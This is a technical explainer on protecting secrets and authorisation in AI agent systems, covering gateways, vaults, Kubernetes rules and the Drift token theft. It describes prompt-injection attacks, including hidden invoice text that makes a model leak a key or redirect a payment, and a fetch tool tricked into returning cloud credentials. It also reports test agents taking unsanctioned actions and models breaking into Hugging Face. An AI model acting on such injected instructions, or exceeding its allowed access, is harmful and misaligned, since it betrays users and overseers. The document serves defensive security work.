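A token that permits one payment to supplier 88 does limited harm if it leaks. Agents also depend on secrets that permit much more, such as the private key for the payment agent's certificate, a refresh token for Alice's cloud storage, or the API key for an outside text-recognition service. The agent's software has to use these secrets, but the language model that chooses the next step never needs to read them.

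### Why a secret the model can read is exposed

A language model can copy an API key from its input into its output as easily as it copies an invoice number. Even without an attacker, secrets can reach the model and leave again by several routes:

| Where the secret is | How it gets there | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A developer writes an API key into the agent's instructions | The model repeats it in an answer, or the software logs the whole prompt |
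| Memory | The agent saves notes on a task, including a password somebody typed | The notes reappear in a later task, perhaps for another user |
| Tool output | The agent reads a support ticket or settings file that contains a key | The model includes the text in a message to another agent |
| Environment | An administrator puts the key in a setting that programs on the machine can read | The agent runs a command that prints the settings, and the output goes to the model |

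An attacker can also ask the model for its API key. For example, an invoice could contain hidden text instructing the model to put the key in the payment reference, which the payee will see. Instructing the model to keep the key secret is a weak defence, because the model may follow the hidden text instead.

An agent that can run commands or open files may find a key stored in the environment, even if the key never appears in the prompt. NIST warns that agents can come across orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain more access.

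Cloud platforms can expose credentials in a similar way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) AgentCore Runtime runs each user's session in its own small virtual machine. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code inside that machine can obtain the agent's AWS credentials by calling an internal address. If the agent has a tool that fetches any web address the model chooses, hidden instructions might get the model to fetch that internal address, and the tool would return the credentials in its output. AWS also tells customers to check whether the agent's network tools can reach a management server on the same machine.

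A company should therefore treat a secret as exposed if the model can read it, or can get a tool to read it.

### Separating the model from the credentials

The October 2026 version of Raut's agent extension to transaction tokens divides an agent system into two layers. The inference layer runs the model and produces plans and tool calls. The infrastructure layer executes the tool calls, handles credentials and enforces policy. Raut puts all token requests in the infrastructure layer, because an attacker can influence what the model writes, and sets four rules:

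- The model must have no tool or function that performs token exchange.
- The model's output must not go directly into a token request. The infrastructure layer has to validate and approve it first.
- Credentials must not appear in the model's prompt, its output or any other text it processes.
- The infrastructure layer must request a token for every call to a protected resource, whatever the model's output says.

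The last rule applies when hidden instructions make the model write "this payment is pre-approved, so skip authorisation". The sentence has no effect because no code acts on it.

The validation rule matters most for Alice's payment, but it is the least specific. Raut lets each company decide what to check. Software that only confirms that the amount is a number could meet the rule, and would then request a token for €120,000. A useful check compares the output with a record of the task that the model can't change.

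The separation is also harder to maintain when an agent writes and runs its own programs. If that code runs in the same process as the infrastructure layer, it may be able to read tokens from memory or call the exchange function directly, even though the model has no tool for doing so.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the payment agent has been assigned to pay invoice 4471. Its infrastructure layer holds the transaction token that came with the task, and the model has only a description of the task.

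1. **The model proposes a payment.** Its output contains no token and no address for the payment service:

```
{
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "invoice": "4471",
  "payee": "supplier-88",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "amount": "1200.00"
}
```

2. **The infrastructure layer checks the proposal.** It confirms that the agent may use this tool, then compares the invoice, payee, currency and amount with the signed details in the transaction token.
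3. **It obtains a token.** It authenticates to the token service with its own certificate and asks for a replacement token that permits only this payment. It takes Alice's name and the €1,200 limit from the token it already holds, not from the model's output.
4. **It sends the request.** It attaches the new token and calls the payment service at an address that an engineer set in advance.
5. **It returns the result.** The payment service makes its own checks and pays. The model receives only "Invoice 4471 paid" and a reference number.

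If the model proposes €120,000, the second step fails and the infrastructure layer never requests a token. If hidden instructions make the model add "user: CFO", the infrastructure layer rejects the unknown field. The model can't redirect the token to an attacker's server either, because it doesn't control the address.

The last step needs care because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages, which could expose the token to the model. *Outbound Credentials*, the documentation for a commercial gateway from Permit, describes removing the credential from each response before the agent sees it. The gateway can easily remove a token it has just attached, but it is harder to remove a different secret, such as a new API key that the agent asked the service to create.

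### Harness, gateway or sidecar

Raut describes three places to put the token exchange:

- **Harness:** code around the model, usually in the same process as the rest of the agent. It intercepts each tool call, obtains a token and makes the call.
- **Gateway:** a separate system on the network path. It intercepts the agent's outgoing requests and adds the tokens.
- **Sidecar:** a companion process beside the agent, often in its own container on the same machine. The agent reaches it over a local connection.

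The main difference is what an attacker can reach after getting code to run in the agent's process, for example through a malicious plugin.

| | Where the secret lives | What the attacker can reach | What the design costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | In the agent's process | The tokens and any keys in memory, which the attacker can copy and use elsewhere | Little extra delay, but every agent needs the code in its own programming language |
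| Gateway | On another system | The gateway, through which the attacker can make any request it allows, and the agent's own login to the gateway | An extra network step, a shared point of failure, and controls that stop traffic going around it |
| Sidecar | In a neighbouring process | The sidecar, through which the attacker can make any request it allows, and its memory if the attacker takes over the machine | One more process to run and update for every agent |

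A harness stops the model from revealing secrets, but it doesn't protect them from other code in the same process. AWS says its managed harness adds no security layer between the caller and the virtual machine. A harness may still be enough for an agent that can't run code or load plugins and has only a few fixed tools, such as "pay_invoice".

A gateway keeps the secrets further away, but it has to read each request to add a token. The company must therefore protect the gateway as a system that handles every invoice in readable form. All traffic must also go through it. AWS warns that when a gateway sits in front of an agent, its checks do nothing if callers can reach the agent directly. An agent that bypasses an outgoing gateway has no token for the payment service, so the service would refuse its request. But the agent could still send Alice's data to an attacker's website unless network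 rules block it.

The gateway can also hide who made the request. AWS's gateway, for example, can log in to other services on its callers' behalf with its own service role. As with any shared service account, the receiving service then can't identify Alice or the payment agent unless the gateway also sends a delegated token or a transaction token.

A sidecar avoids the trip to another system. It should make the outgoing call itself, because passing the token to the agent would put it back in the agent's process. It also has to check which local program is calling, since other programs on the machine may be able to connect to it. For sidecars on its own platform, AWS recommends opening only the local ports they need.

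Putting several agents on one machine weakens these protections. AWS lets agents share an instance (a virtual server), but any code on the instance can read the credentials available to it. AWS's documentation therefore says that agents on the same instance must be mutually trusted. Alice's document agent reads files from strangers, so it shouldn't share an instance with the payment agent.

For payments, it is probably best to combine checks in the harness with a gateway or sidecar that holds the secrets. The harness can give the model a quick, clear refusal when it proposes the wrong amount. The gateway or sidecar has to repeat the check against the signed task, because an attacker who controls the agent's process can switch off the harness.

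### Vaults and brokers

A vault encrypts the secrets it stores and releases them to programs that prove their identity. A credential broker sits between the agent and the secret. It may exchange a long-lived secret for a short-lived one, or make the call itself and return only the result to the agent.

The safest credential to release is one that works only once. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime with IBM Verify, HashiCorp Vault, MCP Server*, a post on a personal blog, gives a healthcare example in which a vault creates a new database login for each tool call and revokes it afterwards. An attacker who copied the login would have very little time to use it. The database must let the vault create and delete logins. If an outside service accepts only one fixed API key, the vault cannot issue a shorter-lived one, so a broker should keep the key and make the call itself.

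AWS documents a large commercial version. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* describes AgentCore Identity, which manages agents' identities and keeps their credentials in a "token vault". Suppose Alice's assistant needs to fetch an invoice from her cloud storage:

1. Alice approves the connection once. The vault stores the resulting OAuth tokens, encrypted with a key that either the company or AWS manages.
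2. When the assistant runs, AgentCore Identity issues it an AWS-signed token that identifies both the assistant and Alice.
3. The developer has marked the function that fetches invoices with a short annotation. AWS's software library sees it and asks the vault for the credential.
4. The vault checks the request, even if it approved an identical one a second earlier. It releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it.
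5. The library supplies the credential to the function, which makes the call. AWS logs the operation.

AWS says the separate check on every request protects users' data from malicious or misbehaving agent code. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says the service separates storing credentials from using them, to help ensure agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens.

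That is plausible for OAuth, where the agent can work with a short-lived access token while the refresh token stays in the vault. It is less convincing for API keys, which the library can also fetch. An ordinary API key has no short-lived version, so the code that receives it holds the long-term secret. In another mode, AgentCore Identity validates the user's access token and forwards the whole token to the agent's code, which can read the user's details from it. The agent's process handles these credentials even though the model doesn't have to see them. AgentCore Identity used this way is therefore closer to a harness with a well-protected store behind it than to a gateway.

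Much also depends on how the customer sets up the service. The assistant can identify Alice by sending her signed login token, and the service checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry time. The assistant can also send her name as plain text, which the service doesn't verify. AWS recommends using plain-text names only for development, or when the company establishes the user's identity elsewhere. If Alice's company used them carelessly, compromised code in the assistant could send Ben's name and receive the tokens that the assistant had obtained for him. AWS also warns that the permissions its command-line tool generates are too broad for production use.

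### The broker as a target

The main objection to this design is that it puts many secrets in one place. An attacker who compromises the broker might get every key in the company, rather than the one API key that a compromised agent might expose. The broker also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from requesting actions it is allowed to take.

Defenders of brokers can reply that the secrets exist anyway and would otherwise be scattered through settings files and logs. AWS points out that fixed credentials are also easy to copy and hard to replace. A central store gives the company one place to protect, monitor and replace them.

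The company can also limit which credentials each agent can get from the broker. AWS lets administrators write rules about which agent identity may fetch which stored credential, so a hijacked document agent couldn't fetch the key for payments. The company can also divide the broker's work. Project Navi (2026), a small company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes separate containers for an untrusted software-development agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner. Separate brokers for finance and marketing would reduce the damage from a break-in at either.

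It is better still for the broker to store fewer credentials. If it exchanges Alice's current login for a token when a task needs one, it doesn't have to keep her refresh token. The broker still needs its own credential to make the exchange, and anyone who controls the broker can use that credential. All of these measures limit the damage from a compromised agent much more than from a compromised broker.

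The broker also gives some protection if an agent is hijacked. The attacker can't copy the secret and use it later from another computer. Every request has to go through the broker, which can limit the number of requests, check each one against the task and keep a log. If the company notices the hijacking, it can cut off that agent without replacing the secret. But the broker will still fulfil a harmful request that fits the agent's permissions and the task.

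### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of organisations. The tokens came from Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Customers connected Drift to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, which made it a kind of broker.

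Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, and downloaded material from several repositories. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. According to Mandiant's final summary, they also stole secrets from environment variables, which are settings that programs on a machine can read.

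*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of Salesforce data, which they searched for more secrets, such as passwords and AWS keys. On 9 August they used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

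Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several hours studying how it worked. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs and searched the stolen text, where it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers may have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

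Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the export, and told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August. Clari/Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke each key themselves.

Okta, which makes login software, was also a Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers tried and failed to access the company's Salesforce system with a stolen token. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, and the attackers connected from an unapproved one. CyberScoop compares this with the security company Zscaler, where the same attackers reached customer and internal data.

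These accounts allow a reasonable estimate of what each control would have done:

| Control | Likely effect on the theft |
|---|---|
| Keeping tokens away from the model | None, because the attackers took them from Drift's cloud environment |
| A vault that checks the identity of each program | Uncertain. It would have helped only if the attackers couldn't run code as a program entitled to the tokens. |
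| Proof of possession | It would have made copied tokens useless, provided the attackers couldn't copy the private keys too |
| Accepting tokens only from Drift's network addresses | It would probably have stopped the exports, as it did at Okta |
| Narrower permissions | They would have reduced the loss wherever Drift could read more than it needed |
| Access tokens that last an hour | Little, since Cloudflare's export took three minutes and a stolen refresh token might have provided new ones |
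| Keeping secrets out of support requests | The export would still have succeeded, but would have contained no API tokens |

The entry for vaults remains uncertain because the public accounts are incomplete. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers entered Drift's AWS environment or why the tokens were there. If Drift's own software could fetch every customer's token, an attacker who controlled that software could probably have fetched them too, even from a vault.

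Address restrictions have the strongest evidence, because they stopped an actual attempt to use a stolen token. Clari/Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, so other customers could in principle have applied the same rule, but Okta notes that many online services don't offer this setting. The rule also wouldn't have stopped attackers who sent their requests from Drift's own servers.

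Okta also recommends proof of possession through DPoP, a feature of the products it sells. DPoP would have helped only if Salesforce had required it for these tokens and Drift had kept its private keys out of the attackers' reach.

The method worked again within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025 attackers compromised Gainsight, another business application, and used stolen tokens to enter an undisclosed number of Salesforce systems. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and says this attack didn't affect it either.

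## How do host, network and cloud protections use an agent's identity?

Okta's address rule stopped the Drift attackers even though their token was genuine, because the rule didn't depend on the token. Machines, networks and cloud platforms can apply similar rules to agents. A request should go through only if it passes both an application check and an infrastructure check, so that an attacker needs both a valid token and access to a machine on the right network.

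Both checks should also refer to the same agent and the same task. Suppose the network confirms that the caller is the document agent, which may connect to the payment service to look up payment dates. The payment service then confirms that the attached token lets the payment agent pay invoice 4471. Both checks pass even though the document agent is using another agent's token, because no check compares the two agents' names.

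### What each layer can check

| Layer | Identity it works with | What it can block | What it has no information about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed process or virtual machine | The container or session | Access to other agents' files and memory | Alice, and whether a permitted action makes sense |
| Workload identity | The program, judged by its account and image | A program that doesn't meet the conditions for a name | Alice and her task |
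| Encrypted connections between services | The certificate of the calling program | Callers that the service's rules don't list | Alice, and often the content of the request |
| Outbound allowlist | The agent's network address, label or certificate | Connections to unlisted destinations | Alice, and whose account at the destination receives the data |
| Cloud role | The role that the agent has taken on | Cloud operations outside that role | Alice, unless something narrows the role for her request |
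| Data-store policy | Whoever logs in to the store | Access to particular tables, rows or files | Alice, if the agent logs in as itself |

Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw there could let a hijacked agent reach other containers. A sandbox such as gVisor adds a second kernel between the agent and the shared one to intercept the agent's requests to open files or start programs. A virtual machine has its own kernel. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform for running agents that puts each agent's MCP servers in separate containers, so a compromised tool can't read the agent's files, though the containers still share an internal network connection. None of these measures stops the payment agent from sending a wrong but permitted payment.

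Workload identity, such as a SPIFFE name, lets the layers outside the sandbox refer to the agent inside it. Without it, network rules have to rely on addresses, which may change when a container restarts. Bill Mulligan, who helps maintain the networking software Cilium, says the core of its work is giving each agent "an identity in the network" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A service mesh is software that adds mutual TLS to the connections between programs without changing the programs. It can then enforce rules about which programs may connect to which. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) applies this to Agent2Agent by tying each Agent Card, the file in which an agent advertises its abilities, to an approved workload identity and using the mesh to control which other agents may call that agent.

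An outbound allowlist limits where an agent can send data. If the document agent may connect only to the invoice archive and the text-recognition service, hidden instructions can't make it upload invoices to an attacker's website. But if the attacker also has an account with the text-recognition service, the agent could still send the invoices to that account, because the allowlist checks only which service the agent connects to.

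### Cloud roles and data stores

A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends a separate role for each agent, with a permission boundary that caps what anyone can later add to it. Conditions can restrict the role further, for example to certain hours or to requests from the company's private network.

A role normally applies to all of an agent's work. AWS says that the execution role on AgentCore Runtime covers every operation, and that the runtime's settings can't narrow it for a single invocation. The agent can request temporary credentials with a session policy, a list of permissions that limits what those credentials allow. But if the agent makes that request itself, its process still has the execution role's credentials, and an attacker who controls the agent can use them. The execution role should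 therefore permit very little, and a separate component should obtain the narrower credentials.

Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes such a component for Amazon's S3 file storage. A gateway validates the token that identifies the user and the agent, works out which folders both may read, and asks AWS for a session limited to those folders. In Red Hat's demonstration, the session lasts 15 minutes. AWS then applies this rule to every file request:

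effective permission = role policy ∩ session policy

If the user and the agent have no folders in common, the gateway refuses before it contacts AWS, and the agent gets no credentials.

AWS reliably stops the agent from exceeding the session it received. Red Hat calls AWS a backstop for mistakes in the gateway, but this is only partly right because the gateway writes the session policy. If the gateway wrongly includes the salary folder, AWS will allow access to salaries whenever the underlying role permits it. Some other services can't narrow credentials this finely. For Slack, the gateway in this design filters each call itself, so there is no second check at the destination.

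The data store can apply the most detailed rules, but it needs to know who is asking. If the payment agent logs in to the invoice database as "finance-automation", the database can't enforce a rule that Alice may see only her own department's invoices. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, decides this separately for each of an agent's four tools:

| Tool | Whose authority the call uses | Reason |
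|---|---|---|
| Company documents | The employee's | Results should match what the employee could read directly |
| Email | That of the employee who approved the message | The agent only proposes the message, and never holds a mail token |
| BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | The agent's | The work uses a fixed set of tables |
| An outside ticketing service | The employee's | Only the employee can grant access to that account |

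The BigQuery choice is reasonable because passing the employee's identity through would take extra engineering, and a fixed set of tables already limits the agent. But it means every employee who can use the agent can get answers from the same tables. Stevens also warns that whoever controls the application's backend can act as any recently active employee in the company's own tools.

### Policy decisions and AuthZEN

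A policy decision point works out whether the rules allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, such as a gateway, blocks it or lets it through. Keeping the two separate lets a company write a rule once and apply it at many gateways.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard way for enforcement points and decision points to communicate. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group finalised the standard in January 2026. The enforcement point sends a subject (who), an action, a resource and, optionally, a context (the circumstances). The decision point returns "true" or "false", and may add a reason or a requirement for a stronger login. The standard doesn't specify the language that rules are written in, so a company can replace its policy software without rebuilding every gateway.

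Alice's payment could produce this request:

```
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "user",
    "id": "alice"
  },
  "action": { "name": "pay" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "invoice",
    "id": "4471",
    "properties": {
      "payee": "supplier-88",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount": "1200.00"
    }
  },
  "context": {
    "caller": "payment-agent",
    "token_agent": "payment-agent",
    "txn": "7f3a-90c2",
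    "approved_amount": "1200.00",
    "image_approved": true
  }
}
```

The standard has one subject and no dedicated field for an agent acting for that subject. Here the company has put the agent in "context", under names it chose. Another company might make the agent the subject and put Alice in the properties. Both arrangements would comply with the standard, but rules written for one wouldn't work with the other.

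The gateway can also send several questions together and have the decision point stop at the first refusal. The questions could be whether Alice may make the payment, whether the agent may, and whether the task allows it. That would implement the intersection of the three sets of rights if the gateway requires every answer to be "true".

Gazitt and colleagues state that the decision point must trust the enforcement point, here the gateway, to send correct values, since the gateway also has to carry out the decision. A compromised gateway could report a €9,000 payment as €1,200, or fail to carry out the decision. The company can reduce the risk of false values by sending the signed transaction token to the decision point, which can then read the approved amount directly from the token. The payment service would still have to compare the actual payment with that amount.

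There are some signs that AuthZEN is being adopted. The Dutch government's IT organisation, Logius, has published the *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, although it adapts an earlier draft of the standard. A KubeCon India presentation, *Zero Trust for Autonomous Agents* (2026), uses AuthZEN in a design where each agent's network blocks all traffic by default and a gateway checks every request with a policy engine.

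### Combining three kinds of evidence

Suppose Alice's company puts a gateway in front of its payment service. For invoice 4471, the gateway would work as follows.

1. The payment agent connects with mutual TLS, and the gateway reads the agent's name from its certificate.
2. The gateway validates the transaction token. The token identifies Alice, invoice 4471, the €1,200 limit and the nearest agent in the chain.
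3. The gateway looks up the state of the agent's machine, such as whether the running container image is still an approved one.
4. It compares the name in the certificate with the nearest agent in the token.
5. It sends everything to the decision point, which applies the company's rules.
6. If the answer is "true", the gateway forwards the request with the transaction token. It logs the decision under "7f3a-90c2" in either case.

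Each kind of evidence catches a different problem:

| Situation | Certificate | Transaction token | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | Payment agent | Payment agent, €1,200 | Approved | Allowed |
| The document agent copies the token | Document agent | Payment agent, €1,200 | Approved | Refused, because the names differ |
| The payment agent requests €9,000 | Payment agent | Payment agent, €1,200 | Approved | Refused, because the amounts differ |
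| Someone has altered the payment agent | Payment agent | Payment agent, €1,200 | Changed | Refused, because of the machine |

Evidence of the machine's state is the hardest to keep current. With SPIRE's default certificate lifetime, it may be almost an hour old, though a monitoring system could report changes sooner.

The agent's mutual TLS connection ends at the gateway, so the payment service has to get the agent's identity some other way. In *Agyn*, the gateway passes the identity to every later service. The payment service should accept it only from the gateway.

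IBM Research's *When an agent acts on your behalf who holds the keys* proposes a single trusted gateway between agents and tools, which combines SPIRE's evidence about the agent with a login server's evidence about the user. Tallam argues that passing through a gateway once is inadequate, and that systems should check authority at every retrieval, delegation and combination of results. Tallam compares this to web encryption, which companies once reserved for sensitive pages but now use everywhere because deciding case by case was more work than encrypting everything. This is only an analogy, and a policy check usually takes more work than encrypting a message already on its way. For Alice's company, a sensible middle course seems to be a gateway at each sensitive service, with the service also making its own check against the token.

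### Two users and two agents on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is widely used software for running containers, in units called pods, across many machines. A namespace is a named group of resources within Kubernetes, and a service account gives a pod an identity.

Suppose Alice's company runs the payment agent and the document agent in a namespace called "finance-agents", each in its own sandboxed pod with its own service account. The payment gateway is in another namespace, "payments". This service mesh rule admits only the payment agent:

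```
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: payment-callers
  namespace: payments
spec:
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals:
        - company.example/ns/finance-agents/sa/payment-agent
```

The last line identifies the trust domain, namespace and service account, but the rule doesn't list any users. Alice may pay up to €10,000 and Ben, the intern, may not pay at all, but only the decision point has that information.

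In the first of three example requests, Alice asks the payment agent to pay invoice 4471. In the second, a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the document agent, which is working for Alice, call the payment service. In the third, Ben asks the payment agent to pay €5,000 to a friend's company, and his request carries an accurate transaction token.

| Check | Alice, through the payment agent | Alice, through the document agent | Ben, through the payment agent |
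|---|---|---|---|
| May this program connect? | Yes | No, so the network ends the connection | Yes |
| May this agent make the payment? | Yes | Not reached | Yes |
| Does the payment match the token? | Yes | Not reached | Yes |
| May this user make the payment? | Yes | Not reached | No |
| Result | Paid | Stopped by the network | Stopped only by Ben's permissions |

The network stopped the second request because the document agent has no reason to contact the payment gateway. Alice's own rights would not have stopped it, since she is allowed to make payments. But Ben's request looks identical to Alice's at the network level, because both come from the same agent on the same machine and go to the same destination.

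Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) demonstrates parts of this arrangement on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. A policy engine allows access only to documents that both the user and the agent may read. Bob, one of the users, can open three of five documents directly, but only two through an agent called "summarizer-tech", because that agent has no access to administrative files. Carol, who has access only to human resources, asks the same agent for a financial report, and the engine refuses solely because of her permissions. The engine also refuses any agent request without a user, so the company's unattended Friday payments would need a separate rule.

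The network test comes from a two-week trial in January, described in Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026). When a pod in an unauthorised namespace tried to contact an agent, the mesh reset the connection before any web request reached the agent. But the trial's rules admitted whole namespaces, so agents in the same namespace could all call each other. Under such rules, Alice's document agent could have reached any service that admitted the "finance-agents" namespace. Rules for payments should name individual service accounts instead.

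The demonstration also shows that the layers can identify different things. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) reports that when summarizer-tech opens a document, the certificate identifies a shared component called "agent-service", and only the token identifies summarizer-tech and the user. A network rule therefore can't admit one summariser and refuse another. Red Hat says its software can give agents their own certificates where the deployment supports it.

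The tokens in the demonstration put the agent in "sub" and Alice in "act", the reverse of the token exchange standard that Red Hat cites as its model. Another company's service would read such a token as Alice acting for the summariser. The demonstrations are good evidence that existing components can be made to enforce both kinds of limit, but they cover a few requests in a system that one company built.

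### A healthcare company's nine agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents that a healthcare technology company ran in production, in what the paper calls a 90-day deployment. The agents could run commands, query databases and send messages. The design has four layers: gVisor sandboxes on Kubernetes, sidecars that hold the credentials, an outbound allowlist for each kind of agent, and labels that mark text the model should distrust.

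Tallam cites this as a deployment that used those controls. The original paper is less clear, because its abstract says the company deployed the architecture but its comparison of security at each stage lists the sandboxes, sidecars and allowlists under a Kubernetes "target". The nine agents ran on ordinary virtual machines, which the company improved in three versions between 3 February and 9 March 2026. The last version added filtering of domain-name lookups and logging of outgoing traffic, but still had no sandbox or allowlist for each agent.

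An audit on 11 March produced four high-severity findings, all of them exposed credentials on these machines:

| Finding | Machine |
|---|---|
| Twelve credentials in a file that runs when a user logs in | Galadriel |
| A credentials file that any program on the machine could read | Galadriel |
| Another credentials file with the same fault | Boromir |
| An AWS key for using AI models, in a login file | Gandalf |

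The company fixed all four the same day. Six of the nine machines had nothing worse than low-severity findings. Some medium-severity findings, involving scattered settings files, were still open when Maiti wrote the paper. The findings show that an ordinary fleet of agents had accumulated exposed secrets, but not whether the four-layer design would have contained an attack, because it wasn't yet in place. Maiti matches the design to eleven attack patterns from an earlier study, claiming in the abstract that it covers all eleven and in the conclusion that it covers nine, but reports no test that replayed those attacks.

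Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model's response, and slows sequential file reads by 20 to 40 per cent. The paper's allowlists need regular maintenance because large websites keep changing their network addresses. They also leave large gaps, because research agents may contact GitHub and operations agents may contact Slack and Telegram, where outsiders can also have accounts.

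Another AI agent carried out the audit, and it had remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this access made it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company restricted the agent's cloud permissions and kept its activity logs where it couldn't change them, but an attacker who took it over could still have reached every other agent.

### Two boundary failures in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. No agent escaped its sandbox. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which let the agents do much more than it intended to authorise.

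OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure during internal tests and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. A service shared by many isolated agents can therefore give all of them a way out. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent one compromised workload or supporting service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks on its own.

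For Alice's company, the first incident is a reason to base each agent's allowed destinations on its task. The second is a reason to protect shared components, including the policy gateway, as carefully as the payment service.

### Where the layers fail to connect

The most direct way for an agent to bypass the gateway is to connect to the payment service itself. To prevent this, the network should block all connections by default, and the payment service should accept only the gateway's certificate. A less obvious risk is that the payment agent's cloud role lets it write directly to the ledger's database, so it can change the accounts without contacting the payment service. The company therefore has to compare cloud roles with network rules, even though different teams often manage them.

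A shared cloud role has the same faults as a shared service account, and would give the document agent the payment agent's permissions. AWS also warns against letting an agent take on a user's role, which amounts to impersonation. Even separate roles can gradually gain permissions the agents shouldn't have. AWS describes teams that add a permission after each "access denied" error without asking whether the agent should have made the request. An agent may try many routes to a goal, so it could keep triggering these errors.

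Some components allow a request when a check fails, as the platform in Tallam's account did when it couldn't bind a session to a workspace. AuthZEN reduces this risk by treating an error in an individual decision as "false". But if the decision point crashes, it returns no decision and the gateway's settings determine what happens, so for payments the gateway should be set to refuse. A gateway can also miss a refusal, because the decision point can return "false" inside a successful web response. If the gateway's code checks only that the call succeeded, it would let the payment through.

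A component may also ignore a rule that it can't enforce. In its January trial, Red Hat found that the mesh's basic component ignored restrictions on the type of web request, such as a rule allowing only reads and submissions. Those restrictions need an additional proxy, but an administrator reading the configuration would have thought they were already active.

Logging also failed without error messages in the same trial, because the agents sent their activity records to the wrong port and a filter discarded some of the remaining records. A company can find many of these faults by making requests that should fail: a payment from the document agent, a payment for Ben, and a payment while the decision point is switched off. It should confirm that the payment service refuses each request and that each attempt appears in the logs.

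## What can go wrong when every identity check passes?

Suppose a criminal has altered the PDF of invoice 4471 by adding an instruction in white text on the white page. It directs any software that reads it to pay account 9917, on the grounds that the supplier has changed banks. The document agent then reports 9917 as the supplier's account. In this version, the payment service takes an account number instead of a supplier's name, so the assistant copies the number into its token request. The authorisation server issues the token, and the payment agent sends €1,200 to the criminal.

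| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the caller the payment agent, running approved software? | Yes |
| Did Alice delegate the payment of invoice 4471? | Yes |
| Is the token genuine, current and sent by the right agent? | Yes |
| Is the amount within every limit? | Yes |
| Does the account match the token? | Yes, both contain 9917 |
| Did the account number come from a source entitled to set it? | Nobody checked |

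Only the last question would have exposed the fraud. Surapani and colleagues describe two relevant graphs. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can go. The invoice archive belongs in both, because the agents need permission to read it and it supplies text that nobody has vetted. Identity checks cover only delegation. Surapani and colleagues want systems to evaluate both graphs at every tool call.

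A source can provide useful information without having the authority to decide what an agent does. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent may use a trusted directory to identify that contact, but it must not add a recipient because a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in somebody else. Restricting the form of an answer doesn't stop a source from exceeding its authority. If a workflow accepts only "yes" or "no" to the question "is this draft approved for external release?", a "yes" from the wrong source can still release the draft.

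### Can narrower permissions prevent it?

A permission limits what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. The UK institute's test agents, for example, used permitted internet access for actions nobody wanted. Tallam accepts that even perfect authorisation would leave a system open to prompt injection. SQL injection, an older attack, hid commands in database queries. Developers dealt with it by separating commands from data, and Tallam thinks prompt injection probably needs a similar separation.

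People usually reply that the permissions were too broad. Ibrahim and Li argue that prompt injection, stolen privileges and harmful mistakes all stem from the agent having too much authority while it runs. If the payment agent could pay only supplier 88's registered account, the service would refuse a request to pay account 9917, regardless of the model's input.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) sets up a comparison between a broad token and three narrower alternatives. The broad token has a valid signature, audience, subject, task and expiry time, but no limit on actions or resources. The first alternative adds a list of permitted actions and resources, the second also requires proof of possession through DPoP, and the third sends each request to a separate policy engine. A hijacked agent's request for an unlisted resource would pass the broad token's checks. Under the alternatives,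 the service would refuse the request, and the agent would then get a chance to recover.

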